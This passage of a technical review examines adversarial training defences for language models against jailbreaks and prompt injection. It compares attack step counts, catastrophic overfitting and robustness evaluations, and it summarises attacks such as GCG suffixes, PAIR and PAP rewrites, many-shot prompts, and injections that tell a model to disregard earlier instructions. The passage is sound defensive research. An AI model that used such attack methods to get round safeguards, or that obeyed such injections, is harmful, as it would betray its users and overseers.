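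*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that before the collapse, a network relies partly on features that several classes share, and that afterwards it has lost them almost completely. This loss may be as much a consequence of the collapse as a cause.

A third account, in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that someone has trained a model to respond to. In this account, the single-step perturbation acts as the trigger, and the network learns to respond to it instead of to the image. This is close to the older idea of label leaking. Another explanation is in the title of *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026). *SORA* (2026), which proposes a new fast attack for training,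 still uses plain FGSM as the baseline for judging whether a method overcomes the collapse.

Developers of image classifiers thus have several working remedies but no agreed explanation for the failure. Without knowing the cause, it is hard to say whether single-step training would fail the same way in language models.

### Costs on one scale

The table compares the compute used by the vision methods with that used by CAT and CAPO. Each figure is a multiple of the compute for the same training run without an attack. All figures come from counting passes except GradAlign's, which is based on measured time.

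| Method | Ten attack steps | One attack step |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, standard | 11 | 2 |
| Image classifier, GradAlign | | about 6 |
| Image classifier, free | | about 1, at an equal total number of passes |
| CAPO | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| CAT | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Single-step adversarial training saves proportionally more compute for image classifiers than for language models. Going from ten steps to one cuts compute by a factor of 5.5 for an image classifier, but only 4 for CAPO and 1.9 for CAT.

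The entry for free training is correct for each pass through the network, but the method may need many more passes to reach the same robustness, as Wong and colleagues' timings showed.

### How far the vision results carry over

The vision experiments train networks from random weights, while CAT and CAPO briefly fine-tune a finished chat model. The CIFAR-10 collapse at epoch 23 came after roughly 9,000 weight updates, whereas CAT makes 780 and CAPO 360. Fine-tuning may therefore end before a collapse has time to develop, though the number of updates is only a rough guide because their size also differs. A pretrained model also lacks the random initial weights that make an image classifier's loss nearly linear at the start. Training only small LoRA matrices may not prevent collapse either, since a network with four filters collapsed.

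Giving the attack a target could help or hurt. An untargeted attack on a classifier is computed from the correct label, which is how the label leaks into the perturbation, whereas CAT's attack is computed from a harmful answer. But the desired response in CAT's experiments is always the same refusal, so the model could learn to refuse whenever it detects a perturbation, without needing any other information from it. It would still answer the ordinary conversations, which contain no perturbation. Nobody has shown that this happens. In vision, however, training on targeted attacks has not always prevented the failure. Shafahi and colleagues describe an early ImageNet model that was trained on targeted single-step attacks and resisted them, but broke down completely under a targeted multi-step attack.

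Vision and language models are also tested differently. Vision researchers attack the trained model with small pixel changes within the ball used in training, so a collapse shows up as robust accuracy near zero. Developers of language models usually test with jailbreaks made of real text, far outside the ball. A model could lose its resistance to embedding attacks without much change in GCG's success rate, and GCG could have a high success rate for reasons other than a collapse. The direct equivalent of the five-step check on image classifiers would be an embedding attack at the training radius with many more steps than training used.

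## Experiments on the number of attack steps in language models

It is still unclear how many attack steps continuous adversarial training needs for language models. In one experiment, a single step protected a small model against GCG about as well as ten, but the test was too small to detect anything except a very large difference. In another, ten steps gave slightly better protection than five but did much more damage to the model's ordinary abilities. Both experiments also changed how far the perturbation could move, so neither isolates the effect of the number of steps.

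### CAPO with one step

Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma, their smallest chat model, using CAPO with one attack step instead of ten. They set the step size to the radius of the ball and left the other settings unchanged. As a control, they trained Gemma on CAPO's preference loss without an attack.

| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | GCG success | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
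| Original model | 70.0% | 38.9 | 71.4 | 41.5 |
| Preference loss, no attack | 67.5% | 38.8 | 80.8 | 52.2 |
| CAPO, ten steps | 17.5% | 37.5 | 68.8 | 37.1 |
| CAPO, one step | 7.5% | 36.4 | 66.8 | 36.5 |

Training with one attack step lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points relative to the original model, and training with ten steps lowered it by 52.5. MMLU scores fell by 2.5 and 1.4 points, respectively. Xhonneux and colleagues describe the one-step model's robustness as comparable to the ten-step model's and its loss of utility as slightly worse.

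The control shows that the protection comes from the perturbations. Training with the same loss on the same data but without perturbations stopped GCG on only one more request out of 40. Phi-3-Mini trained this way became vulnerable to one more request, and a second preference loss without attacks changed the result by at most one request on either model.

The attack also looks more damaging to utility when CAPO is compared with the control instead of the original model. Gemma's ARC scores rose by about ten points when it trained without perturbations, a rise that Xhonneux and colleagues do not explain. On ARC-Easy, one-step CAPO scores 14 points lower than the control, and ten-step CAPO scores 12 points lower.

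Another useful control would be to add a random perturbation of the same length. If random noise protected the model as well as the attack did, even the single gradient computation would be unnecessary. Xhonneux and colleagues do not report this experiment.

### Three successes against seven

GCG succeeded on 3 of the 40 test requests after one-step training and on 7 after ten-step training. Suppose the two models were equally vulnerable, and chance alone divided the ten successes between them. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as three to seven:

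$$2\sum_{k=0}^{3}\frac{\binom{40}{k}\binom{40}{10-k}}{\binom{80}{10}}\approx 0.31.$$

A difference this large would therefore appear almost one time in three without any real difference between the models.

GCG attacked both models on the same 40 requests, so a paired test could be more sensitive. The paper doesn't give the per-request results that this test needs. In the case most favourable to finding a difference, GCG broke the ten-step model on all three requests where it broke the one-step model, and on four others. If the models were equally robust, the chance that all four of those requests would favour the same model is $2\times(1/2)^4=0.125$, still well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

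The experiment doesn't show that the two models are equally robust either. An approximate 95 percent interval for the difference in attack success rate runs from 25 points in favour of one step to 5 points in favour of ten. GCG succeeded on 7 requests against the ten-step model, so it would have had to succeed on at least 16 of 40, or 40 percent, against the one-step model for Fisher's test to find that model significantly worse. The test would need about 170 requests per model to detect a true difference between 7.5 and 17.5 percent four times out of five. Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 of the 320 requests in the HarmBench test set because running GCG on all of them would have taken too much compute.

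The gap in utility is also small. On 5,700 MMLU questions, one-step CAPO scored 1.1 points lower than ten-step CAPO, a little over one standard error if the two sets of answers are independent. But it also scored lower on both ARC tests.

These calculations account only for chance in the choice of test questions. A second training run with a different random seed might give different results, and the paper reports one-step results for only one model and one attack. The ten-step model answered all 40 harmless requests, but the paper doesn't report how often the one-step model refuses such requests. A model that refuses more often would also be harder for GCG to break.

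The single step also ends on the surface of the ball, which ten short steps may not reach. The one-step model may therefore have trained on larger perturbations, which would fit its lower GCG success rate and lower test scores.

### Five and ten steps against prompt injection

Chen and colleagues compared five and ten attack steps when they tried training with embedding attacks to defend against prompt injection. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that teaches a model to prefer one response to another while staying close to a frozen copy of itself. The preferred response performs the user's task, and the other follows the injected instruction.

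This attack inserts ten extra vectors into an injection already written in ordinary text, whereas CAT shifts the embeddings of the existing prompt. The vectors start as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". The AdamW optimiser then adjusts them for five or ten steps to make the model more likely to obey the injection. Chen and colleagues tried placing the vectors in random gaps within the injection, together at a sentence boundary, and together at the injection's end.

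| Attack in training | Steps | Injection success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | AlpacaEval2 | SEP utility | Mean of six utility scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 98.1% | 46.5 | 82.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 | 46.9 |
| Fixed text only | | 1.8% | 46.7 | 84.4 | 24.0 | 55.9 | 47.3 |
| Random gaps | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3 | 82.6 | 18.3 | 60.7 | 48.2 |
| Random gaps | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4 | 79.8 | 17.2 | 57.0 | 43.9 |
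| Sentence boundary | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2 | 83.0 | 18.4 | 57.8 | 48.1 |
| Sentence boundary | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9 | 69.7 | 16.9 | 50.2 | 38.4 |
| End of injection | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7 | 83.5 | 19.6 | 54.8 | 46.4 |
| End of injection | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9 | 80.4 | 17.0 | 50.0 | 43.0 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. AlpacaEval2 and SEP utility measure how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed reference answer. The mean also includes a science test and a second mathematics test.

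Ten attack steps gave an injection success rate between a third and a half lower than five steps did, in every placement. The test has 9,160 examples, so the fall from 3.3 to 2.2 percent is about 100 fewer successful injections, far more than chance in the choice of examples would produce. Doubling the steps also lowered the mean utility score by 3 to 10 points. The worst case was the sentence boundary placement, where the MMLU-Pro score fell from 45.2 to 25.9.

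Some of the extra protection may come from this loss of ability. An injection counts as successful only if the model carries out the injected task, so a model that follows instructions less well will also obey fewer injections. That loss can't easily explain the results for random gaps, where SEP utility with ten steps stayed above the undefended model's score but injection success still fell from 7.0 to 4.4 percent.

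No embedding attack did better in training than fixed text. Attacks succeeded 1.8 percent of the time against a model trained only on injections written from templates, and the model kept its utility. This baseline is much stronger than the control for CAPO, where training without perturbations gave almost no protection. The difference is that Chen and colleagues' fixed text already contains attacks similar to those in the test.

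The success rates in the table count a test example as broken if any of six simple injections works. The injections place an instruction before or after the data, tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions, or insert a fake response followed by a new instruction. None of them adapts to the model, and the model trained on fixed text fails against most adaptive attacks. The table therefore can't show whether ten embedding steps would help against a determined attacker. Chen and colleagues list the fixed text under one "simulated attack step", but it involves no gradient step, so it doesn't test $K=1$.

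More steps also let the extra vectors move further, because Chen and colleagues state no radius limiting them. An AdamW step moves each coordinate by roughly the learning rate of 0.0005, so a vector with 4,096 coordinates can travel about 0.16 in five steps and 0.32 in ten. A run of ten steps at half the learning rate would have shown whether the extra gradient computations or the extra distance caused the change.

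### Attack success on models with fixed weights

More gradient steps make an embedding attack on a fixed model stronger. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, attacked three chat models with one, two, five and ten steps. They left out requests that a model already answered without an attack. The table shows how often each attack produced a harmful answer when it used the exact gradient.

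| Attack steps | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 32.4% | 59.9% | 41.4% |
| 10 | 35.6% | 72.1% | 49.3% |

The requests came from HarmBench, and each percentage has a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 6 points on either side. On all three models, one-step attacks succeeded a little over a third as often as ten-step attacks. A random start, which helped single-step training of vision models, changed the one-step success rate by less than two points.

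On JailbreakBench, a second collection of harmful requests, the pattern was less regular. The success rate on Qwen2.5 was 22 percent with one step, 10 percent with two, 40 percent with five and 60 percent with ten. Only 50 requests were used, so chance may explain part of the dip at two steps. The step size may explain more of it. Ciosek and colleagues tuned it for a five-step attack, and two of the four values they tried were a fifth and two fifths of the radius. With those values, two steps cover at most 40 or 80 percent of the radius, while their one-step attack always covers all of it, so their results partly reflect how far the attack travels.

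These results measure the strength of an attack against given weights. None of the three models was adversarially trained during the experiment, so the results do not show how robust a model trained on that attack would be. Adversarial training could make a single step more or less effective.

The success rate also counts only perturbations that produce a harmful answer. CAT and CAPO train on every perturbation, including those that make the harmful answer more likely without producing it. An attack that succeeds a third as often may therefore provide much more than a third of the useful training signal.

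### The value of extra steps after adversarial training

Some evidence suggests that adversarial training makes a single attack step more effective. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) studied whether such training makes a model's internal computations easier to trace. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on a billion tokens of web text, with an inner attack that took ten steps on the embeddings to try to raise the next-token loss. Elimadi varied the attack radius and the weight of the adversarial loss, then tested each model with a one-step and a ten-step attack.

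| Radius in training | Weight of adversarial loss | Loss added by ten steps | Loss added by one step | One step as a share of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1.642 | 0.735 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.655 | 0.502 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.407 | 82% |
| 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.556 | 0.452 | 81% |
| 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.413 | 0.356 | 86% |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.495 | 0.416 | 84% |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.321 | 89% |

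The radius is a multiple of the average embedding length, and the losses are in nats (natural-log units). Elimadi gives the loss added by the ten-step attack and the absolute gap between the ten-step and one-step attacks. Subtracting the gap from the ten-step figure gives the one-step figure, assuming the ten-step attack is stronger.

A one-step attack achieved less than half as much as a ten-step attack against the model with no adversarial training, but 77 to 89 percent as much against the adversarially trained models. The percentage was highest for the most robust model. If chat models behave the same way, the success rates that Ciosek and colleagues measured overstate how much extra steps add once adversarial training has begun.

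This doesn't mean that one-step attacks would have been enough to train those models. All six trained on ten-step attacks, which may have kept the loss close to linear. The image classifier that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed also had a nearly linear loss until shortly before it collapsed.

The same comparison can be used to check for such a collapse, and it takes little compute. Elimadi rejected any model for which the two attacks differed by more than 0.10 nats. Two of the six models failed, with differences of 0.104 and 0.153 nats, even though they had trained with ten attack steps. Both had the lower weight on the adversarial loss.

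### Changing the radius at a fixed number of steps

Elimadi's runs also varied the radius with $K$ fixed at ten. Doubling the radius from 0.05 to 0.10 reduced the loss added by the ten-step attack by 24 percent at the lower weight and 27 percent at the higher one. It also lowered the model's score on a task in which the model must complete a date range with a year later than the starting year. At the higher weight, the score fell from 0.559 to 0.442, compared with 0.671 without adversarial training. On a task of identifying which of two people a sentence refers to, accuracy stayed above 99 percent in every run.

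Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius $\varepsilon$ for CAPO on Gemma, but they report the results inconsistently. They measured robustness by the GCG loss, which is high when the attack fails to make the harmful answer likely. According to the main text, a larger $\varepsilon$ made the model more robust and less useful. The appendix shows the opposite trend, with the GCG loss falling from 14.9 to almost zero and the MMLU score rising from 0 to about 39 percent as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.0125 to 0.1. The smallest radius is also 0.00125 in the main text but 0.0125 in the appendix.

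The direction in the main text is more plausible. As the radius shrinks towards zero, CAPO should approach the control without an attack, which kept its MMLU score and stayed vulnerable to GCG, rather than a model that scores zero on MMLU. Elimadi's results also support this direction. But reversing the appendix's figures doesn't work, because the main CAPO model for Gemma trained at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and scored 37.5 on MMLU. The useless model may have trained at a larger radius, since the main text gives a range up to 0.3. The ablation therefore supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

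These experiments on Gemma also produced a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under an embedding attack and the loss under GCG, with a p-value of 0.0075. Xhonneux and colleagues conclude that embedding attacks could replace GCG as a faster test of robustness. The correlation appears to be based on only four models, because with four data points the p-value of a correlation $r$ is exactly $1-r$, which matches the reported values. Four models that differ in radius or loss settings can't show whether the relationship holds for models trained with different numbers of steps.

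### Settings in published methods

Ten steps is the most common choice in the continuous methods below, and most of the experiments vary something other than $K$.

| Method | Model | $K$ | Update rule and $\alpha$ | $\varepsilon$ as listed | What the experiments varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | Gemma | 10 | Sign, 0.001 | 0.1 or 0.3 | No attack setting |
| CAT | Phi-3-Mini | 10 | Sign, 0.001 | 0.1 or 0.3 | No attack setting |
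| CAT | Mistral, Llama 2 | 10 | Sign, 0.0001 | 0.05 | No attack setting |
| CAT | Zephyr | 10 | Sign, 0.0001 | 0.075 | No attack setting |
| CAPO | Gemma | 10 | Sign, 0.001 | 0.1 | $K$ and $\alpha$ together; $\varepsilon$ |
| CAPO | Phi-3-Mini | 10 | Sign, 0.001 | 0.05 or 0.1 | Training without an attack |
| Fu and Wang's version of CAT | Llama 2, Vicuna | 10 | Unit-length gradient, 0.01 | 0.05 | Penalty on singular values |
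| DPO with embedding attack, Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 | 5 or 10 | AdamW, 0.0005 | None stated | $K$ and placement |
| Continued training, Elimadi | GPT-2 Small | 10 | Unit-length gradient | 0.05, 0.075, 0.10 | $\varepsilon$ and loss weight |

The table gives two values of $\varepsilon$ where the main text and the list of settings disagree. For Gemma, they disagree on CAT but not on CAPO, so the radius listed for the one-step experiment, 0.1, is consistent. The $\varepsilon$ values are not all on the same scale, because Xhonneux et al. and Elimadi set the radius relative to the average embedding length.

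Latent adversarial training also takes several steps, eight in the version that He and colleagues used for classifiers.

Xhonneux and colleagues compared one attack step with ten only for CAPO. The ordinary conversations in CAT's training data might offset some of the damage from a single large step, but reducing the number of steps would also save less compute in CAT than in CAPO.

An experiment that tests the effect of $K$ alone would keep $\varepsilon$ fixed and choose a step size for each $K$ that lets the attack reach the edge of the $\varepsilon$-ball. Wang and colleagues came close to this when they compared 10 to 40 steps on image classifiers. For language models, comparing one, two and five steps would be most informative, because Ciosek and colleagues found most of the increase in attack success in that range.

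## Testing few-step training with stronger attacks

A model can resist the attack it trains on and still fail against others. For CAT and similar methods, the largest known failures come from rewritten requests and, on very short prompts, from added tokens. Small shifts in a request's embeddings don't reproduce either kind of attack, however many steps are used. Training on real text can have the same problem if the text is fixed or the search for it is weak.

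### Two ways for a low training loss to mislead

Take one harmful request and a trained model. Let $a_K$ be the highest log-probability of the harmful answer that the training attack reaches in $K$ steps. Let $a_{\text{ball}}$ be the highest that any perturbation within the training radius could reach, and $a_{\text{text}}$ the highest that any real prompt for the same request could reach. Then

$$a_{\text{text}}-a_K=\underbrace{(a_{\text{ball}}-a_K)}_{\text{search gap}}+\underbrace{(a_{\text{text}}-a_{\text{ball}})}_{\text{coverage gap}}.$$

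A low training loss shows that $a_K$ is low, but it is misleading if $a_{\text{text}}$ is still high. The search gap is never negative, and more attack steps can shrink it. More steps don't affect the coverage gap, because it depends on which inputs the ball contains. The coverage gap is negative if the ball contains perturbations worse than any real prompt.

Strong attacks give lower bounds on $a_{\text{ball}}$ and $a_{\text{text}}$, which suggests a test in three stages:

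1. Freeze the trained weights and run the training attack, for instance a single step at radius $\varepsilon$.
2. Keep $\varepsilon$ and raise the number of steps to, say, 100, with steps long enough to cross the ball. Repeat from several random starting points and keep the most harmful result for each request, since an attacker needs only one success.
3. Attack with real text, using searches that differ from one another, such as GCG suffixes and rewrites by a second language model.

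If the second-stage attack succeeds where the first failed, the training attack missed perturbations inside the ball that break the model. If the second-stage attack fails and the third succeeds, the ball left out the inputs that break the model. The radius has to stay fixed in the second stage because any model fails at a large enough radius. In image classifiers, the second stage exposes catastrophic overfitting. A model that refuses everything passes all three stages, so the test also needs harmless requests.

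### Checks on CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues ran embedding attacks on their trained models at the training radius and found the models more resistant than the originals. They attacked the original models at a radius of 0.05 and the trained models at the same radius or larger, so the comparison doesn't favour the trained models. This resembles the second stage of the test, but their main models were trained with ten attack steps, so the result is reassuring mainly about ten-step training.

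They then removed the limit on the perturbation. The loss on the harmful answer fell to zero for every model, so the attack could force that answer with near certainty. They concluded that the models' robustness doesn't come from obfuscated gradients, which keep an attack from finding perturbations that would succeed.

Passing this check is necessary but doesn't rule out catastrophic overfitting. An attack with no limit on its perturbation can leave the ball, so its success is weak evidence about the loss surface inside it.

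Transferred attacks offer another check for obfuscated gradients. If a model has them, suffixes optimised on a different model may work better than suffixes optimised on the model itself. The transfer tests in *MIXAT* showed the opposite for CAT. GCG suffixes optimised against the CAT model broke it on five of 40 requests (12.5 percent), while those optimised against the original Zephyr model broke it on one (2.5 percent).

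Xhonneux and colleagues also tried text attacks other than GCG and PAIR, including a "simple adaptive attack" from earlier jailbreak research that combines a hand-written prompt template with a random search for a suffix. It succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3-Mini and on none after CAT or CAPO. But they ran it with its published commands, and a determined attacker would redesign the template for the new model.

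Another attack, which fills the prompt with 64 examples of a chatbot agreeing to harmful requests, succeeded in 17.5 percent of cases against Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO. GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, had failed on every request against the same model. The claim of "up to 100%" robustness for this model therefore covers only those three attacks.

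### A correlation from four models

The case for replacing slow GCG tests with embedding attacks rests on a correlation of 0.99 between the two losses, which appears to come from only four Gemma models. No other number of models fits the published p-value of 0.0075. A correlation that rounds to 0.99 would give a p-value of at least 0.06 with three models and at most about 0.002 with five.

A standard 95 percent interval for the true correlation runs from 0.68 to almost 1, and the method behind it is itself rough with so few points. A single extreme model can also produce nearly the whole correlation, as in this invented example:

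| Model | Loss under embedding attack | Loss under GCG |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The correlation is 0.993 (p = 0.007), even though the two attacks rank the first three models in opposite orders. A spread this wide is plausible, because the GCG losses Xhonneux and colleagues report for different radii range from near 0 to 14.9.

Four models can support the claim that the two losses tend to move together across very different settings, but not the claim that an embedding attack would reveal which of two similar models is more robust. A correlation with GCG also provides no evidence about attacks that rewrite the request.

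### Suffixes on short prompts

In the password-checking task of He and colleagues, robustness to continuous perturbations clearly fails to carry over to text. The table compares attack success rates on this task and two tasks with longer inputs, all using Pythia-1.4B. The attacks are GCG and one that tries up to 500 random suffixes.

| Task | Attack | No defence | LAT | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
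| Film reviews | GCG | 97% | 14% | 19% |
| Film reviews | Random suffixes | 73% | 1% | 5% |
| Spam detection | GCG | 96% | 29% | 11% |
| Spam detection | Random suffixes | 55% | 11% | 3% |
| Password checking | GCG | 92% | 88% | 4% |
| Password checking | Random suffixes | 92% | 51% | 0% |

LAT did slightly better than R2D2 on film reviews and somewhat worse on spam. On password checking, LAT gave almost no protection against GCG, although the model still classified every unaltered input correctly.

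He and colleagues attribute this to the short inputs. The ten-token suffix makes up a third to almost half of an attacked password prompt, but at most 9 percent of an attacked review or email. LAT shifts the internal vectors of tokens already in the prompt. Adding a few tokens to a long text may have a similar effect, but adding ten to the end of a twelve-token prompt probably doesn't.

The random suffixes help separate the two gaps. They involve no gradients or gradual improvement, yet they broke the LAT model half the time. If ordinary random text is enough, the training attack probably missed a whole class of inputs, and a more thorough search of the same region would not have found them. The result for He and colleagues' own method suggests the same. This method computes its attacks on a pruned copy of the model, which should weaken them, but it held GCG to 52 percent on this task.

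Neither result is conclusive, because the two methods also differ in which weights they train. He et al. didn't vary the number of attack steps or test CAT on passwords. An embedding attack with many steps at LAT's training radius would settle the question. If it failed while GCG succeeded, only the coverage gap could explain GCG's success.

### Requests that at least one attack breaks

Different attacks often succeed on different requests, so an average success rate can understate how many requests are vulnerable to at least one attack. Dékány and colleagues therefore count a request as broken if any attack in their set elicits a harmful answer. The set contains direct requests and six attacks, including GCG, PAIR, PAP's persuasive rewrites, and published human jailbreaks. They used 40 requests from HarmBench.

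| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 85% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 12.5% | 55% | 67.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 7.5% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 70% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 5% | 72.5% | 92.5% |
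| Qwen2.5 14B | MixAT | 5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 70% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | CAT | 12.5% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MixAT | 7.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

On Llama 3, PAIR succeeded about as often after CAT as before it. Testing only with GCG would miss this, because CAT worked well against GCG on all four models. MixAT, which also runs the embedding attack on rewritten requests, cut the share of broken requests to between 7.5 and 25 percent.

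CAT's standard run is longer than MixAT's, so Dékány and colleagues also trained Zephyr with CAT on the short schedule. Three of their runs separate the embedding attack from the rewriting:

| Requests in training | Embedding attack | GCG | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | 12.5% | 75% | 45.6% |
| Rewritten | No | 55% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewritten | Yes | 2.5% | 12.5% | 93.6% |

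Either component alone left about three quarters of the requests open to at least one attack, while the two together left an eighth. The last column gives results on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound risky. These results show that the combination did not gain its robustness by refusing more often, though CAT alone refused over half of the harmless requests.

This is the best available evidence of a coverage gap in continuous adversarial training. The first and last rows use the same kind of inner attack but apply it to different requests. Applying the attack to rewritten requests in only a tenth of the batches cut the share of broken requests from 75 to 22.5 percent. The experiment doesn't show whether CAT's attack also has a search gap, because Dékány and colleagues didn't vary its number of steps.

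The CAT results vary considerably with the random seed. Three rounds of attacks on one CAT model, each with a different seed, succeeded on 70, 40 and 55 percent of requests. PAIR's success rate alone ranged from 5 to 42.5 percent. An attacker could try all three rounds, so that model's true vulnerability to this set of attacks is at least 70 percent. Three such rounds against MixAT succeeded on 12.5, 17.5 and 15 percent of requests, well below CAT's lowest result. In a test on 240 requests without GCG, at least one attack succeeded on 56.2 percent after CAT and 6.7 percent after MixAT.

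### R2D2 and weak searches over real text

R2D2 trains on real tokens, but GCG's low success rates against it also overstate its robustness. Adaptive dense-to-sparse optimisation, a 2024 attack, succeeded 26.5 percent of the time against the R2D2 model, where earlier token-level attacks had scored near zero. It starts with mixtures of many vocabulary items and gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. The result is still a string of tokens, the kind of input that R2D2 trains on, so the attack's success is evidence of a search gap. R2D2 had learned to resist the suffixes that GCG finds, but the new attack found more effective ones.

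Adversarial training can also fail to cover rewritten requests. In Dékány and colleagues' tests, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, but PAP succeeded on 65 percent of requests and human jailbreaks on 45 percent.

The wording of requests matters too. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but would answer "Could you please tell me a story?" It showed the same pattern with requests for bomb-making instructions. The training data consists mostly of commands, and the model seems to have learned to refuse the grammatical form as well as the content.

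Dékány and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the HarmBench requests with 40 harmful ones from XSTest. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 rose from 7.5 to 87.5 percent. At least one of four attacks broke R2D2 on 95 percent of the new requests, the same as for the undefended model. The rates were 35 and 50 percent for two versions of CAT and zero for MixAT.

Even a low PAIR score on the original requests can be due to chance in the search. Rewrites that PAIR developed against the CAT model broke R2D2 on 20 percent of requests, while those it developed against R2D2 itself broke it on only 7.5 percent. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 60 percent for PAIR on the same model. Because a single failed search is weak evidence of robustness, the second and third stages of the test call for repeated attempts.

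Models trained with MixAT were less robust when the attacks were computed in advance, which also points to a search gap. The share of requests that at least one attack broke rose from 12.5 to 25 percent on Zephyr and from 25 to 52.5 percent on Llama 3. Both versions used the same kind of inputs, so the difference comes from whether the attacks are recomputed as the model changes.

### Fixed and searched prompt injections

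The gap between weak and strong tests is even larger for prompt injection. The Llama model that Chen and colleagues trained only on fixed text uses an existing defence called Meta-SecAlign. The six simple injections succeeded against it in 1.8 percent of test cases, but an adaptive attack that evolves its injections with a genetic algorithm succeeded in 89.1 percent.

The genetic attack had up to 800 attempts per case, compared with six for the fixed test, so the number of attempts could explain part of the difference. Results from another attack, PISmith, suggest that this part is small. PISmith first uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections for the model under attack. It then succeeded in 95.1 percent of cases with only ten attempts per case.

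The excellent results on the training examples were little evidence of how the model would behave on others, because an attacker can use a different injection or seek a different response. A comparable run with the same loss lowered the log-probability of the response that obeys the injection to about −400 on its own training data, which makes that exact response practically impossible.

Chen and colleagues changed two things. They replaced the fixed injections with ones that a language model had searched for against the current weights, and they replaced the DPO loss with their own, SecPO. Both losses reward a high value of the margin

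$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x_{\text{ref}})}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x_{\text{ref}})}\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original model. The response $y_w$ performs the user's task, while $y_l$ follows the injected instruction. The prompt with the injection is $x_{\text{inj}}$. DPO gives this prompt to the frozen model as well, so $x_{\text{ref}}=x_{\text{inj}}$, whereas SecPO gives the frozen model the prompt without the injection.

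The choice of reference changes how soon an example's gradient becomes very small. The gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $m$ is the margin, so it shrinks as the margin grows. Under DPO, the reference is the original model given the prompt with the injection, and it tends to prefer $y_l$. The model in training therefore gets a large margin just by improving on an insecure baseline. When the reference uses the clean prompt instead, the original model prefers $y_w$, and the same progress produces a smaller margin.

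Suppose the injection shifts the original model's log-odds towards $y_l$ by 50. With $\beta=0.1$, a DPO margin of 5 then corresponds to a SecPO margin of 0. The two gradients for that example point in the same direction, but SecPO's is about 75 times as large. DPO's margin can therefore also make training look more complete than it is.

Training with each of the two changes separately shows how much each contributes. The table gives success rates for three adaptive attacks. TAP and PAIR both use a language model to rewrite their attempts, but TAP explores several branches at once.

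| Model | Test attack | Fixed injections, DPO | Searched injections, DPO | Searched injections, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genetic | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Genetic | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

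On Llama, the searched injections cut the genetic attack's success rate by a factor of 3.1, and the new loss cut it by a further factor of 2.4. On Qwen, the factors were 1.5 and 4.6. The injections may have contributed less on Qwen because Chen and colleagues reused those from the Llama run instead of searching against Qwen. The fall from 89.1 to 12.3 percent is therefore due in large part to the new loss, not only to stronger attacks. The shares might also have differed if Chen and colleagues had changed the loss first.

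The fixed test shows almost none of this. It gives 1.8 percent for the original defence on Llama and 1.4 percent for the version with searched injections and SecPO. A developer who relied on it would see no reason to spend compute on the search.

These results compare fixed and searched injections, both of which are readable instructions hidden in data, so they don't show that more gradient steps on embeddings would help in the same way. The training search and two of the three test attacks also use language models to refine their wording, so part of the protection may be specific to that style of attack, although Chen and colleagues report improved robustness to GCG.

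### The missing test for one-step training

None of these comparisons varies only the number of embedding steps, so they don't show how much of the search gap in continuous adversarial training comes from taking too few steps. Elimadi's comparison of one-step and ten-step attacks on GPT-2 comes closest, but its stronger attack took no more steps than the attack used in training.

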